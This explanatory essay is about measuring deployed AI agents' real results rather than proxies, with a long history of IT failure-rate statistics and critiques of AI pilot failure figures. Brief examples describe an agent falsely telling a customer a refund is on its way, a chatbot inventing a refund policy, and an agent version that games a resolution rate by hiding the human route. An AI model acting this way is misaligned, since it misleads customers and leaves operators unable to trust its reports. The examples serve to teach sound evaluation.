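# How to measure whether deployed AI agents achieve what organizations intended

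## What success means for a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It combines a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools such as a customer database, a web browser or a payment system, and can work towards a goal over several steps. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy. A deployed agent carries out these multi-step tasks as part of an organization's real work, with limited human direction.

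A deployed agent succeeds if it brings about the intended result, which is the change in the world that the organization wanted from the deployment. For example, the organization may want patients to wait less time for an insurer's approval. But organizations often judge agents by what their software already counts, such as tickets closed or code changes accepted, and those counts can rise with no progress toward the intended result.

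"Limited human direction" covers a wide range. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how much authority to give an agent, defines five levels. At the first, the agent only finds and summarizes information. At the second, it recommends a course of action, and a person decides and acts. At the third, the agent acts, but a person must approve each consequential step. At the fourth, called "bounded" autonomy, the agent carries out a whole class of actions by itself and passes a case to a person when it reaches a set limit. At the fifth, agents coordinate broader work under general supervision. The level affects measurement. An employee who approves every refund will notice many of the mistakes, but once the agent issues refunds alone, nobody reviews ordinary cases, and the agent's log may be the only record of what happened.

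In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and analyzed 86 systems in live or pilot use. They found that in 2025, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The most common reasons for building an agent look easy to count. Higher productivity was named by 80% of respondents and fewer hours of human work by 72%, while only 12% named reducing risk. The survey drew heavily on the researchers' own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as lasting estimates.

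### Why a good answer or a good test score is not enough

An agent's work has to be judged by the state in which it leaves things, whereas a chatbot's answer can often be judged from the text alone. Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The agent must find the order, check the refund policy, send an instruction to the payment system and tell the customer. If the payment system rejects the instruction but the agent still writes "your refund is on its way", the conversation reads well but the customer doesn't get the money. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) lists this mistake, treating an intermediate state as completion, among the typical failures of agents. Errors can also compound, because the agent takes later steps in the false belief that an earlier one worked.

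Developers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, gives an agent real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on the code it writes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, compared those test results with the judgment of people who maintain such projects. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may well be different for newer ones. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback, and it does not interpret the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The result is evidence that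 a pass rate of 60% does not mean a software team could use 60% of the work as it stands.

A benchmark also tends to leave out how an agent behaves when it performs poorly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in use, and proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. This would include whether an agent does the same thing when given the same case again, how well it handles small changes in the input, whether its confidence matches its results, and how severe its failures are. According to the paper, better accuracy does not guarantee any of this on complex real tasks.

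A reliable agent may still be of little use to the organization that runs it. Salman and colleagues write that passing a benchmark establishes technical capability under specified conditions, while productivity and economic value need to be measured in the organization itself. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* likewise calls technical testing crucial but excludes it from impact evaluation, which is the study of whether an intervention had its intended effects.

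### Output, outcome and intended result

The running example is an invented firm that sends 10,000 support contacts a month to an agent. Each contact is one customer request for help. The firm wants customers' problems solved at lower total cost without losing customers. After the agent has been running for a while, the firm's dashboard shows 7,000 contacts, or 70%, as resolved.

An output is what the agent produces or closes, such as a reply, a ticket or a code change. An outcome is what changes for customers, staff or the organization because of those outputs. For example, a customer can log in again, or an employee has an hour free for a harder case. The firm wants to solve problems, lower its total cost and keep customers, which requires several kinds of outcomes.

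The 7,000 on the dashboard is a number of outputs, specifically counted resolutions. These are contacts that the firm's system records as solved under a stated rule, whether or not the customer still has the problem. The rule might be that the customer did not write again, or the firm might use an automated judge, an AI model that scores another system's work as success or failure. The 10,000 is the denominator, the set of cases over which the rate is calculated. It matters as much as the 7,000, because the same agent would probably show a higher rate if the firm had sent it only the easiest contacts.

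The UK guidance uses the hypothetical example of a chatbot on a government website and lists "number of user issues resolved" as an output. The outcomes include changes in calls to the department's call centre and in the time people spend getting what they need. The impacts are more satisfied users and better use of the department's resources. The count of resolved issues comes from the chatbot's side of the conversation, so it can be an output even though a solved problem is a change for the person who had it. Finding out whether people then phone the call centre anyway requires separate data.

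An AI agent can answer a customer's question without achieving what the organization intended. Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy while talking to a customer, and the airline had to pay back $880, as Ivanova (2025) recounts in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. A tally of questions answered would have included that conversation.

The count of closed contacts is a proxy, a measure that an organization uses in place of the result it intended because the measure is quicker or cheaper to observe. Using a proxy can be reasonable, because the support firm will not know for months whether customers are leaving and has to run the agent in the meantime. But a proxy can look good for reasons that have little to do with the intended result.

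### Four ways to look successful without succeeding

The proxy may never have matched the aim. Researchers who study measurement call this match construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether an instrument captures what it is supposed to measure. Construct validity depends partly on coverage, meaning whether the measure takes in the whole aim or only the part that is easy to measure. Many companies have recently judged their use of AI by the number of tokens consumed. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process and that providers charge for. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 58% of respondents said their organization measured the impact of AI this way, and 57% called it ineffective for gauging real value. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* explains that a token count measures what goes into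 the work but not what comes out. The support firm's 70% is a better proxy, but it covers at most one of the firm's three aims, since it doesn't reflect cost or customers who left.

A proxy that starts out sound can fail once people or systems are judged by it. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Token counts, for example, may have helped show which employees were finding uses for AI until companies began to rank people by them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that an employee at Meta had built a leaderboard of the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use, and that the total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Amazon told its staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several of them told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway. It seems that a measure can become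 a target without anyone declaring it one. According to a later report in Fortune (2026), the companies scrapped their internal tracking after employees had set bots to work on useless tasks, and an Amazon executive reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

Those employees knew what they were doing, but gaming can also be unintentional. It means satisfying a measure or check without doing the job it stands for. Suppose the team behind the support agent tries different instructions each week and keeps whichever version gets the highest resolution rate. One version makes it harder to find the route to a human employee. More customers give up, fewer write back, and the rate rises. Everyone on the team may believe the agent has improved. For this reason, finding that a proxy tracked solved problems well in old data is weaker evidence than it might seem, because those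 data come from before anyone was trying to raise the proxy.

In other deployments the good result is real but would have happened anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the agent, and the agent's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's manual on evaluation, distinguishes measuring this effect from tracking benefits. Tracking, which is what a dashboard does, shows whether a desired change is happening but not what caused it. In the UK guidance's chatbot case, user satisfaction goes up and calls to the help centre go down, but the department had overhauled the whole website two months before it launched the chatbot. The fictional evaluators credit the chatbot with part of the improvement, largely because satisfaction rose more sharply after the launch than after the overhaul.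 That evidence is reasonable but not very strong, since a better website might also take two months to show its full effect.

A comparison group would provide stronger evidence. *Test and Learn*, a companion guide to the Magenta Book, describes how a group unaffected by a change can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. An organization can estimate an agent's effect by keeping some cases, customers or teams on the old process as a holdout group. At the support firm, employees used to answer these contacts, and without the agent some customers would have found the answer on a help page. If employees would have solved most of the same problems, the agent's contribution lies in cost and speed, which the number of problems solved does not measure.

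Public claims about agents often skip this step. The Decoder reported that the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its support assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and had done the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also said customers were as satisfied as with human agents. The 700 figure seems to assume that each chat would otherwise have taken up an employee's time. But a chat saves an employee little time if the assistant recites company documents and quickly passes the customer on to human support, as the technology writer Gergely Orosz found it did when he tried it.

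Finally, a gain in one part of an organization can be offset by a loss in another. Salman and colleagues note that an agent is worth having only if it does useful work without requiring too much infrastructure, supervision, correction and risk control, and the costs of these often fall on a different budget from the savings. They add that large gains in speed on particular tasks need not produce equal gains in value, because workers may shift towards the tasks AI has sped up. In the support firm, customers who got nowhere with the agent might phone instead. This would reduce the support team's costs but raise the call centre's, which is why the firm defined its aim in terms of total cost. Losses in quality are harder to see in any budget. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in the company's approach and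 that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for customer support again. Siemiatkowski was giving his own judgment and published no measurements to support it, but it seems at odds with the satisfaction figures from the first month.

### Useful deployments counted as failures

Wrongly concluding that an agent failed gets less attention than wrongly concluding that it succeeded. Statisticians call a result a false negative when it suggests that an intervention had no effect although it did, and HM Treasury's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* uses the same definition. Klarna's case shows how easily people can judge an agent before they have the facts. After the announcement of May 2025, press coverage treated the company as an example of disappointing AI projects, although Klarna said at the time that it was "very much still AI-first". CX Dive reported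 that on an earnings call later that year, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. So the agent had not simply failed, but it is hard to call it a plain success on this evidence, because the $60 million is the company's own figure and again measures cost.

Organizations can also miss a benefit by measuring too early. Pan and colleagues found that teams can measure productivity almost at once by comparing how long a task takes with and without the agent, but need a long period of validation to measure a benefit such as lower risk. An agent meant to catch a rare and expensive error may have costs but no measurable benefit after three months. A manager who reviews it on the same schedule as a support agent could well shut it down. Many projects have also been judged failures for running late or over budget, regardless of whether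 they were useful.

The support firm could make this mistake with the 3,000 contacts that its dashboard does not count as resolved. In some of them, the agent may have identified the customer, found the order and given a summary to an employee, who then finished the job faster than before. Those customers got what they needed, partly because of the agent, but they lower its score. The 70% figure could therefore overstate or understate how well the agent achieves what the firm wanted, and the firm cannot yet tell which.

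## How IT projects came to be counted as failures, and what critics found

Long before AI agents existed, people argued over whether computer systems gave organizations what they had paid for. In the late 1970s the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for the US Congress, examined software that agencies had ordered from outside contractors. GAO's *Contracting For Computer Software Development* (1979) describes nine contracts, only one of which produced software that the customer could use as delivered. Together, the nine contracts cost $6.7 million and took 20.5 years of work, compared with original estimates of $3.7 million and 10.8 years. About three-quarters of the money went on software that never arrived or that nobody managed to use.

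GAO warned readers not to treat the nine cases as typical, because some had come to its attention as failures. It also surveyed 113 federal officials with experience of such contracts, and their answers were much milder. Half said contracts ran over budget more often than not, but 78% said agencies very rarely or never paid for software that then went unused. The officials may have been reluctant to admit to waste, but their answers are still better evidence of how often contracts failed than nine cases that included known failures.

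Robert Glass, who wrote about software practice, recalled in a 2006 column for Communications of the ACM that people in the 1980s liked to cite the GAO study of nine cases as proof of a "software crisis", until a researcher reread it and noticed the warning. Glass then overcorrected by describing all the projects as known failures, when GAO had written this of only some.

"Usable as delivered" was also a strict test. In one of the nine cases, a county could not use the system for retrieving court cases that its contractor delivered. The county's own programmers spent about $17,000 trying to make it work, and the county did eventually use it, so a contract that had failed at delivery became at least a partial success. In another case, the agency let the contractor define the criteria for judging the contractor's own work. An organization does something similar today if it lets an AI agent's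 vendor decide which customer contacts count as resolved.

### The Chaos report of 1994

The Standish Group, an American market research firm, produced the figures that replaced GAO's. For *CHAOS*, published in 1994, it surveyed 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications, or about 23 each. It sorted projects into three types. A successful project finished "on-time and on-budget, with all features and functions as initially specified". A challenged project was in operation but "over-budget, over the time estimate", and offered "fewer features and functions" than planned. An impaired project, which most later writers call a failed one, was cancelled during development. Standish classed 16.2% of projects as successful, 52.7% as challenged and 31.1% as impaired.

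Those percentages were soon taken to describe software projects across the United States. Standish put the number of American projects at about 175,000 a year and later reported that 54,000 failed in 1994, which is 31% of that total. It estimated that companies and government agencies would spend $81 billion on cancelled projects in 1995.

Standish's definitions do not cover every project. A project that finishes on time and within budget but lacks one planned feature isn't successful, because success requires all the features, and it isn't challenged, because a challenged project is also late and over budget. Jørgensen and Moløkken pointed out this gap in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* and guessed that Standish counted such projects as challenged. If so, a project whose only miss was running 1% over budget would fall into the same category as one that cost three times as much as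 planned.

None of the three definitions depends on whether anyone benefited from the software. A project manager at an insurance company told Standish about a team of thirty that delivered an application two years late, more than a year after the company had stopped selling the product it was built for. Under the definitions, that project gets the same label as one that was delivered a month late and served its users well for twenty years.

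Standish also changed its definition of failure. The 1994 definition mentioned only cancelled projects, so an application that a team finished but nobody installed didn't clearly fit any category. *Extreme Chaos* (2001) counted a project as failed if it was cancelled or "never implemented". The reported failure rate fell from 31% in 1994 to 23% in 2000, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

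### A 189% overrun that may have been 89%

The Chaos report also gave an average cost overrun of 189%. Taken literally, this means a project with a budget of $1 million cost $2.89 million. But Standish wrote in the same report that the challenged projects "will cost 189% of their original estimates", which would be $1.89 million, an overrun of 89%.

The second reading is much more plausible. Standish published a table of how many projects fell into each range of overrun, and Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from it and got close to 89%. In the table, 77% of the projects had overruns of 100% or less. Even if every project with an overrun of up to 400% had been at the top of its range, the overruns of the remaining 4.4% would have had to average more than 1,900% to bring the overall average to 189%.

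The wording around the table also suggests that Standish used "overrun" to mean the total cost as a percentage of the estimate. Standish wrote that almost a third of projects had cost overruns of "150 to 200%". In the table, only 10.2% of projects had overruns between 101% and 200%, but 29.6% had overruns between 51% and 100%, which means they cost 151% to 200% of their estimates. Standish seems to have later forgotten this usage, because its subsequent reports gave the 1994 figure as 189% *over* the estimate.

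Readers were just as confused. Jørgensen and Moløkken looked at 50 randomly chosen web documents that mentioned the figure. Half gave it as an overrun of 189%, and the other half as 189% of the estimate or an overrun of 89%. Some applied it to all projects, although Standish had left the successful ones out of the average.

Even 89% is high compared with what other researchers found. Three surveys published between 1984 and 1992, two American and one Canadian, found average overruns of 33% or 34%. Those averages included successful projects, which the 89% leaves out, but this explains little of the difference. Including Standish's 16% of successful projects, and assuming they had no overrun, lowers its average only to about 75%.

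How Standish chose its projects may explain more. In a later edition of its research, Standish wrote that it had contacted "a random sample of top IT executives, asking them to share failure stories". If those were the instructions, the executives probably reported their worst projects. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had selected the projects and what it meant by a cost overrun. Standish replied that explaining the selection would be like giving away its business, and did not answer the second question. The two researchers say they have not proved the figure wrong, since only Standish has the data needed to settle the matter. They also admit they used the figure uncritically in their own earlier work.

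An exaggerated failure rate can make bad results look acceptable, even if it also encourages people to manage projects better. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. A report on the project's performance concluded that this was not so bad, because the industry average was worse.

A change in which projects are sampled can also look like progress. The average overrun Standish reported fell from 189% in 1994 to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 45% in 2000. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that companies improved their estimating that much so quickly, and suggest that Standish may have started to collect a more representative set of projects. The 1996 results surprised Standish because failures rose from 31% to 40% even as the overrun fell. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, reported that the firm held that survey back while it investigated.

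### How accurate forecasts can produce a low success rate

The main problem, which better sampling would not have solved, is that Standish's definitions compare a project with a forecast. A project can miss its budget because the team worked badly or because the budget was too low, and it lowers the success rate either way. The comparison is also one-sided, because a project that costs half of what its managers forecast passes, even though the forecast was poor.

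In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and compared the resulting success rates with the quality of the forecasts. Because they worked only with forecasts and results, they classified projects as successful or challenged and left out cancellations.

| Organization | Quality of its forecasts | Successful by Standish's definition |
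|---|---|---|
| Organization Y | Accurate, with little bias | 35% |
| Landmark Graphics | Usually too optimistic | 5.8% |
| Landmark Graphics, with the bias reversed | Equally far off, but too pessimistic | 94.2% |
| Organization X | Padded, and the least accurate | 67% |

Organization Y had the best forecasts, but nearly two-thirds of its projects were challenged. Landmark Graphics, which made software for oil exploration, tended to promise too much and had a success rate of 5.8%. Eveleens and Verhoef then recalculated the rate with this bias reversed, so that each forecast was as far from the result as before but in the opposite direction. The success rate for the same projects rose to 94.2%.

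Organization X is the most worrying case. It steered its projects by definitions like Standish's, which gave its managers a reason to ask for more than they needed, and they did. Its success rate was 67%, nearly double that of organization Y, but its forecasts were the worst of the three, an example of Goodhart's law. The padding also ties up money that other projects could use, and the success rate doesn't include that cost.

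Standish's founder and chairman, Jim Johnson, was aware of the problem. By his figures for 2006, only 3% of projects with labor costs above $10 million succeeded. In a magazine interview quoted in the blog post *One more study, the same old facts* (2007), he guessed that these had succeeded "because they overestimated their budget, not because they were managed properly."

Some simple arithmetic shows how low an honest forecaster can score. Suppose an organization forecasts the cost, the duration and the functionality of each project, and that its forecasts are unbiased in the sense that each is as likely to prove too pessimistic as too optimistic. It then meets each forecast half the time. If the three are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is

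½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, or 12.5%.

So seven out of eight projects would not count as successful, even if every forecast was only slightly off. To reach a 70% success rate, the organization would have to meet each forecast about 89% of the time, and the easiest way to do that is to add a generous margin to each one.

Real forecasts are not independent, because a project that runs late usually costs more. If projects always met or missed all three forecasts together, the success rate would be 50%. Standish's published success rates, from 16% in 1994 to 41% in 2013, lie between that figure and the rate for independent forecasts. The success rate alone therefore cannot show that the industry forecast badly, let alone that its software was useless. It doesn't show that the industry forecast well either, since many projects were cancelled rather than narrowly missing their forecasts.

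*A study in project failure*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives a similar figure for 214 projects in the European Union. Only one in eight was "truly successful" in meeting its original time, cost and requirements. That is exactly 12.5%, though the match is probably a coincidence. Such a number justifies little alarm until one knows how far the other projects missed their targets.

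### Standish's replies and its new definition

Johnson responded to some of this criticism in Hartmann's 2006 interview, *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*, where he denied that the firm had asked for failed projects. He said the original study was a broad mass mailing, and was perhaps somewhat random because so few people replied. His defense is weak because a low response rate makes a sample less trustworthy. The people who do reply may have unusual experiences or strong opinions. His defense also doesn't explain why Standish's own description mentioned "failure stories".

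Johnson had a better case on other points. Standish paid participants or gave them a gift so that it would not hear only from people who wanted to influence the results. It phoned them to check answers that looked wrong. It kept the data confidential because companies would not have provided it otherwise. Confidentiality is a reason to withhold company names, but it's hard to see why it should prevent Standish from publishing its questionnaire or its definition of an overrun. In the same interview, Johnson said that Standish "wouldn't let anyone see real data" and that its methodology had always been public.

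Johnson also said that the firm classified difficult cases by asking how "a reasonable person" would categorize the project. Some projects that broke all three limits could still count as successes. This is more sensible than the written definitions, but it means that nobody outside Standish could reproduce the figures. When Eveleens and Verhoef put their criticism to Johnson, he answered that readers should regard the data in the Chaos reports as Standish's opinion.

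Johnson agreed with the critics that it is misleading to add the challenged and failed projects together and say that some 70% or 80% of IT projects fail, as many people do. He told Hartmann that this combines projects that may be valuable with projects that have no value. A project that went $1 million over budget might be worth more than one that didn't, if the extra money made the system better.

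Nine years later Standish changed its definition. Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) defines a successful project as one that finishes on time and on budget "with a satisfactory result", whether or not it delivers the features originally planned. Jennifer Lynch of Standish explained in InfoQ's *Standish Group 2015 Chaos Report* that the firm made the change because it had seen many projects that met all three of the old conditions but brought the organization no value and left users and sponsors unsatisfied.

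Standish published the 2015 success rate under both definitions, and it was 36% under the old one and 29% under the new one. The share of failed projects stayed at 19%, so the difference consists of projects reclassified from successful to challenged, though their results were the same. Yet a post on the training site Scrum.org, *Key Lessons from Standish's 2015 Chaos Report* (2015), said that "we're doing at least 7% worse than we think we are". An organization that compared 36% from an older report with the new 29% would see a decline that came entirely from the change in definition.

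The new definition is an improvement, but it still doesn't measure how many projects satisfied their customers. A system that delighted its users but arrived a month late could still be classed as "challenged". The definition may also favor projects with modest or unclear aims. Standish found that 38% of projects with vague goals succeeded, compared with 22% of those with precise goals, and advised organizations to worry less about clarity. But the figures don't show whether vague goals help projects succeed or just make it easier to call the result satisfactory.

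In *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects* (Johnson and Mulder, 2016), Standish's founder wrote that it had kept its data private for 22 years and would now open it to universities that joined a new consortium. The article also mentions, in a somewhat proud tone, that Standish's figures had reached the Dutch parliament and a report for the US president. *Comparative research on IT project failure rates* (Arcidiacono, 2026) still draws on Standish's reports, among others, to argue that failure rates have stubbornly persisted.

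### What other surveys found

Researchers who collected their own data mostly found fewer failures. The best of these studies, *Beyond Chaos* (Gemino, Reich and Sauer, 2007), also shows why reported failure rates differ. It analyzed a British survey from 2002 and 2003 in which project managers described the last project they had completed or abandoned. A manager asked about one recent project is more likely to remember the numbers than an executive asked about 23, and cannot pick the most memorable disaster. The survey recorded exactly how far each of 412 projects had missed its targets, so the researchers could apply several definitions of success to the same data.

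| Rule for counting a project as successful | Share of the 412 projects |
|---|---|
| Met every original target | 17.4% |
| Missed no target by more than 5% | 25.1% |
| Missed no target by more than 10% | 45.2% |
| Missed no target by more than 15% | 56.1% |
| Belonged to a group of projects that performed well overall | 67.7% |

The last row comes from clustering, a statistical method that groups projects with similar results. By far the largest group contained 249 projects, which on average went 7% over budget, finished 2% late and delivered 7% less than planned. The researchers considered this good performance, as many managers would. Under Standish's original definition, most of these projects would count as "challenged".

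In the first row, which uses Standish's rule, the British projects had a success rate of 17.4%, almost the same as the 16.2% that caused alarm in 1994. Yet their average budget overrun was between 13% and 18%, depending on the calculation. An industry can therefore have a success rate of 16% or 17% even if most of its projects come fairly close to their targets.

The two sources differ more seriously on cancelled projects. Managers in the British survey had abandoned 9% of projects, while Standish reported 31% for 1994 and 18% for 2004. Both methods count cancelled projects the same way, so the choice of tolerance cannot explain the gap, and Gemino and colleagues found no obvious reason for it. It may be partly because managers were reporting on their own projects. Those whose projects had ended badly may have been less willing to fill in the survey, and nearly half of the 804 people who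 responded did not give complete figures.

Other surveys used different definitions. Cutter Consortium, an IT consultancy, reported preliminary results from two surveys, with failure rates of 55% for schedule, 50% for budget and 27% for customer satisfaction. Ambysoft, a software consultant's site, let respondents define success, so they could have chosen lenient definitions. They reported success rates of about 70%, in both government and business, for projects that used agile methods, in which teams build software in short rounds and adjust the plan as they go.

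*A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008) probably gives the fairest short answer to the question Standish raised. For it, El Emam and Koru surveyed IT departments around the world in 2005 and 2007. They concluded that the software crisis was "perhaps exaggerated" and that most projects deliver something. But when they counted both cancelled projects and those that finished but performed poorly, they found the failure rate "arguably high for an applied discipline".

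### Rare failures that cost more than all the others

All these rates give each project the same weight. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study large projects at Oxford, argued in 2011 that this leaves out the greatest danger, the projects that run far over budget. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, they examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, in line with the earlier surveys. But a sixth of the projects went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%.

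If both figures are simple averages over projects, that one-sixth alone adds about 33 percentage points to the overall average, more than the entire 27%. The other five-sixths must then have come in slightly under budget on average. So an organization could conclude from its typical project that it manages costs well, even though its next project could overrun badly enough to ruin it.

Project size is part of the explanation. In the 2015 Chaos data, 61% of small projects succeeded but only 6% of the largest ones did. *A reflection on why large public IT projects fail* (2020) calls the evidence that large projects tend to fail overwhelming, but notes that experts disagree about how often they do. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of project sizes. An organization that splits one large project into ten small ones, as Standish recommends, may well lower its risk, but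 it also adds nine projects to the denominator, and that alone can raise its success rate.

An AI agent's resolution rate has the same weakness. In the support firm's figures, giving a customer the wrong delivery date counts as much as deleting the customer's account. The firm needs a separate record of the agent's most expensive errors, because a few of them could outweigh the savings from thousands of ordinary contacts.

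### Questions to ask of any rate

The disputes over IT projects suggest five questions to ask about both the failure rates now quoted for AI and the firm's own claim that its agent resolves 70% of contacts.

- Who or what did they sample, and how did they choose it? If the firm checks the agent's work by reading the conversations that customers complained about, it will get a gloomy picture for the same reason GAO did. If it reads only those that customers rated, it will miss everyone who gave up without a rating.

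- Out of what? The firm divides 7,000 by 10,000. Suppose 1,000 of the contacts it doesn't count as resolved came from customers who left before the agent had finished, and someone decides to exclude them as incomplete. The rate becomes 7,000 out of 9,000, or 78%, without a single additional customer getting help.

- By what definition? It is worth asking for the exact wording and then trying it on awkward cases, as Jørgensen and Moløkken did with the project that was on time but lacked a feature. The support firm would have to decide, for instance, what to do with a customer who got a refund but had asked for a replacement. It should also keep the old definition running for a while after any change, so that it can tell a change in the agent from a change in the counting.

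- When did they judge it? A contact may look resolved when the conversation ends and unresolved a week later, when the refund has not arrived. The error can also go the other way, as with the court system that the county got working after delivery.

- Who judged it, and what did they stand to gain? The British project managers knew their projects well but had an interest in making them look good. The same is true of the team that runs the support agent, and of a supplier that charges for each resolved contact. Their counts may be honest, but someone with nothing to gain from the result should be able to check a sample of them.

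## How to read a failure rate quoted for AI projects

The failure rates now quoted for AI projects range from 20% to 95%. Some come from surveys, some from a few dozen interviews and some from forecasts. Few are about agents alone, because most studies mix agents with chatbots and other kinds of AI. But the five questions drawn from the IT disputes apply equally well to these rates.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

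In August 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, a Fortune newsletter article, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, and a pilot is a limited trial before a full launch. Dozens of other outlets repeated the number, and it contributed to a fall in technology shares, according to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who later reviewed the evidence.

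The number came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers estimated how far organizations had got with two kinds of tools.

| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Piloted it | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

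Each percentage is a share of all the organizations, so 80% had never piloted a custom tool. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. The 95% failure rate combines organizations that never ran a pilot with those whose pilots failed.

Correcting the headline to "75% of pilots fail" would also be wrong, because the table counts organizations. One that ran ten pilots and kept one tool would presumably count as a success. Other organizations may still have been running their pilots when the research ended.

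Challapally and colleagues made the error before journalists did. They write of a 95% failure rate for enterprise AI and describe the remaining 5% in several incompatible ways. It is variously the share of pilots that extract millions in value, the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of enterprises that use AI tools in their workflows at scale. They also write that 95% of organizations are getting "zero return". A tool that saves one department $50,000 a year would be in production and would bring a return, but it wouldn't extract millions. And if 95% of organizations got no return, hardly any of the 40% that successfully implemented a general-purpose tool can have gained from it.

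"Zero return" also differs from "no measurable P&L impact" (P&L means profit and loss), the phrase used two sentences later, because an organization may have a return that it cannot measure. One interviewee, a vice-president of procurement at a pharmaceutical company, asked how to justify a tool that made the team faster when the benefit was "several degrees removed" from revenue or cost.

The study also gives two definitions of success. A note to the chart defines a successful tool as one that its users or an executive credited with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit or both. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and adds that the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot. A support agent that shortens waiting times by 5% could meet the appendix's definition but not the chart's,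 since 5% may not be "marked".

Wiblin calls the bar extremely high because a tool that only breaks even, or that starts to pay off next year, would fail. That is a fair description of the size of the benefit required, but the chart's definition requires very little evidence. A user or executive only has to have remarked on the benefit, which an enthusiastic sponsor could do without measuring anything.

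### Three organizations out of 52

The research included 52 interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Wiblin notes that Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The 5% seems to come from the interviews alone. Five percent of 52 is 2.6, so it probably represents two or three organizations.

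If three of the 52 organizations succeeded, and the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 16%. (The 95% is a statistical convention, unrelated to the headline figure.) If the true rate were above 16%, a sample of 52 would contain three or fewer successes less than one time in forty. If it were below 1%, three or more successes would be equally unlikely. The interviews are therefore compatible with a success rate three times as high as the reported one, or several times lower.

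The critics' figure of a quarter is even less certain. Twenty percent of 52 is about ten organizations, and three successes out of ten give an interval from about 7% to 65%. Wiblin is right that the headline misstated the result, but Wiblin's replacement, that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", has the same faults. The quarter is a share of organizations, not applications, and a gain in productivity was enough to count as a success.

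These intervals also don't account for the largest source of doubt, which is that the sample wasn't random. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organizations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from those that declined. They describe the figures as "directionally accurate" and warn that definitions of success varied between organizations. They also acknowledge that six months may be too short to judge a complex system, which would make the success rate look too low. The research ended in June 2025, so hardly any pilot that finished that year could have been followed for six months.

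Another pair of figures in the report is difficult to reconcile with the 5%. The researchers write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built internally. If those rates are right, more than 5% of custom tools must reach production, unless "deployment" and "production" mean different things. The 67% and 33% may instead be each approach's share of all successful deployments. The accompanying table lists them, as 66% and 33%, under the heading "% of Deployments", and they add up to almost exactly 100. Such shares wouldn't show how often either approach works unless one also knew how many organizations had tried each, and the researchers say they lack precise data on this.

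The advice to buy from outside also deserves some caution because, according to Wiblin, all four people behind the report were developing or selling agent technology, and the report recommends such technology, including NANDA, as the remedy for failing pilots. It doesn't disclose this as a conflict of interest. The conflict is a reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the interviews false.

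The report does show that many more organizations try custom AI tools than keep them, and larger surveys have found the same. Its interviews also give believable reasons, such as tools that don't fit the way people work or that repeat a mistake after someone has corrected it. Perhaps its most useful finding is that workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Any success rate for official projects would miss whatever those workers gained.

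### How "erroneous outcomes" became "85% fail"

An older figure, that 85% of AI projects fail, seems to have started as a forecast about erroneous results rather than failed projects. In February 2018 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. Only 4% of the chief information officers in its survey had implemented AI by then, so there was little experience to base a failure rate on.

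A project can deliver erroneous outcomes and still be worth having. A system that detects credit card fraud will wrongly block some honest customers, perhaps more often in some groups than in others. The bank should want to correct that, but the system might still prevent far more fraud than its predecessor. The forecast did not distinguish a project like this from one whose errors make it useless.

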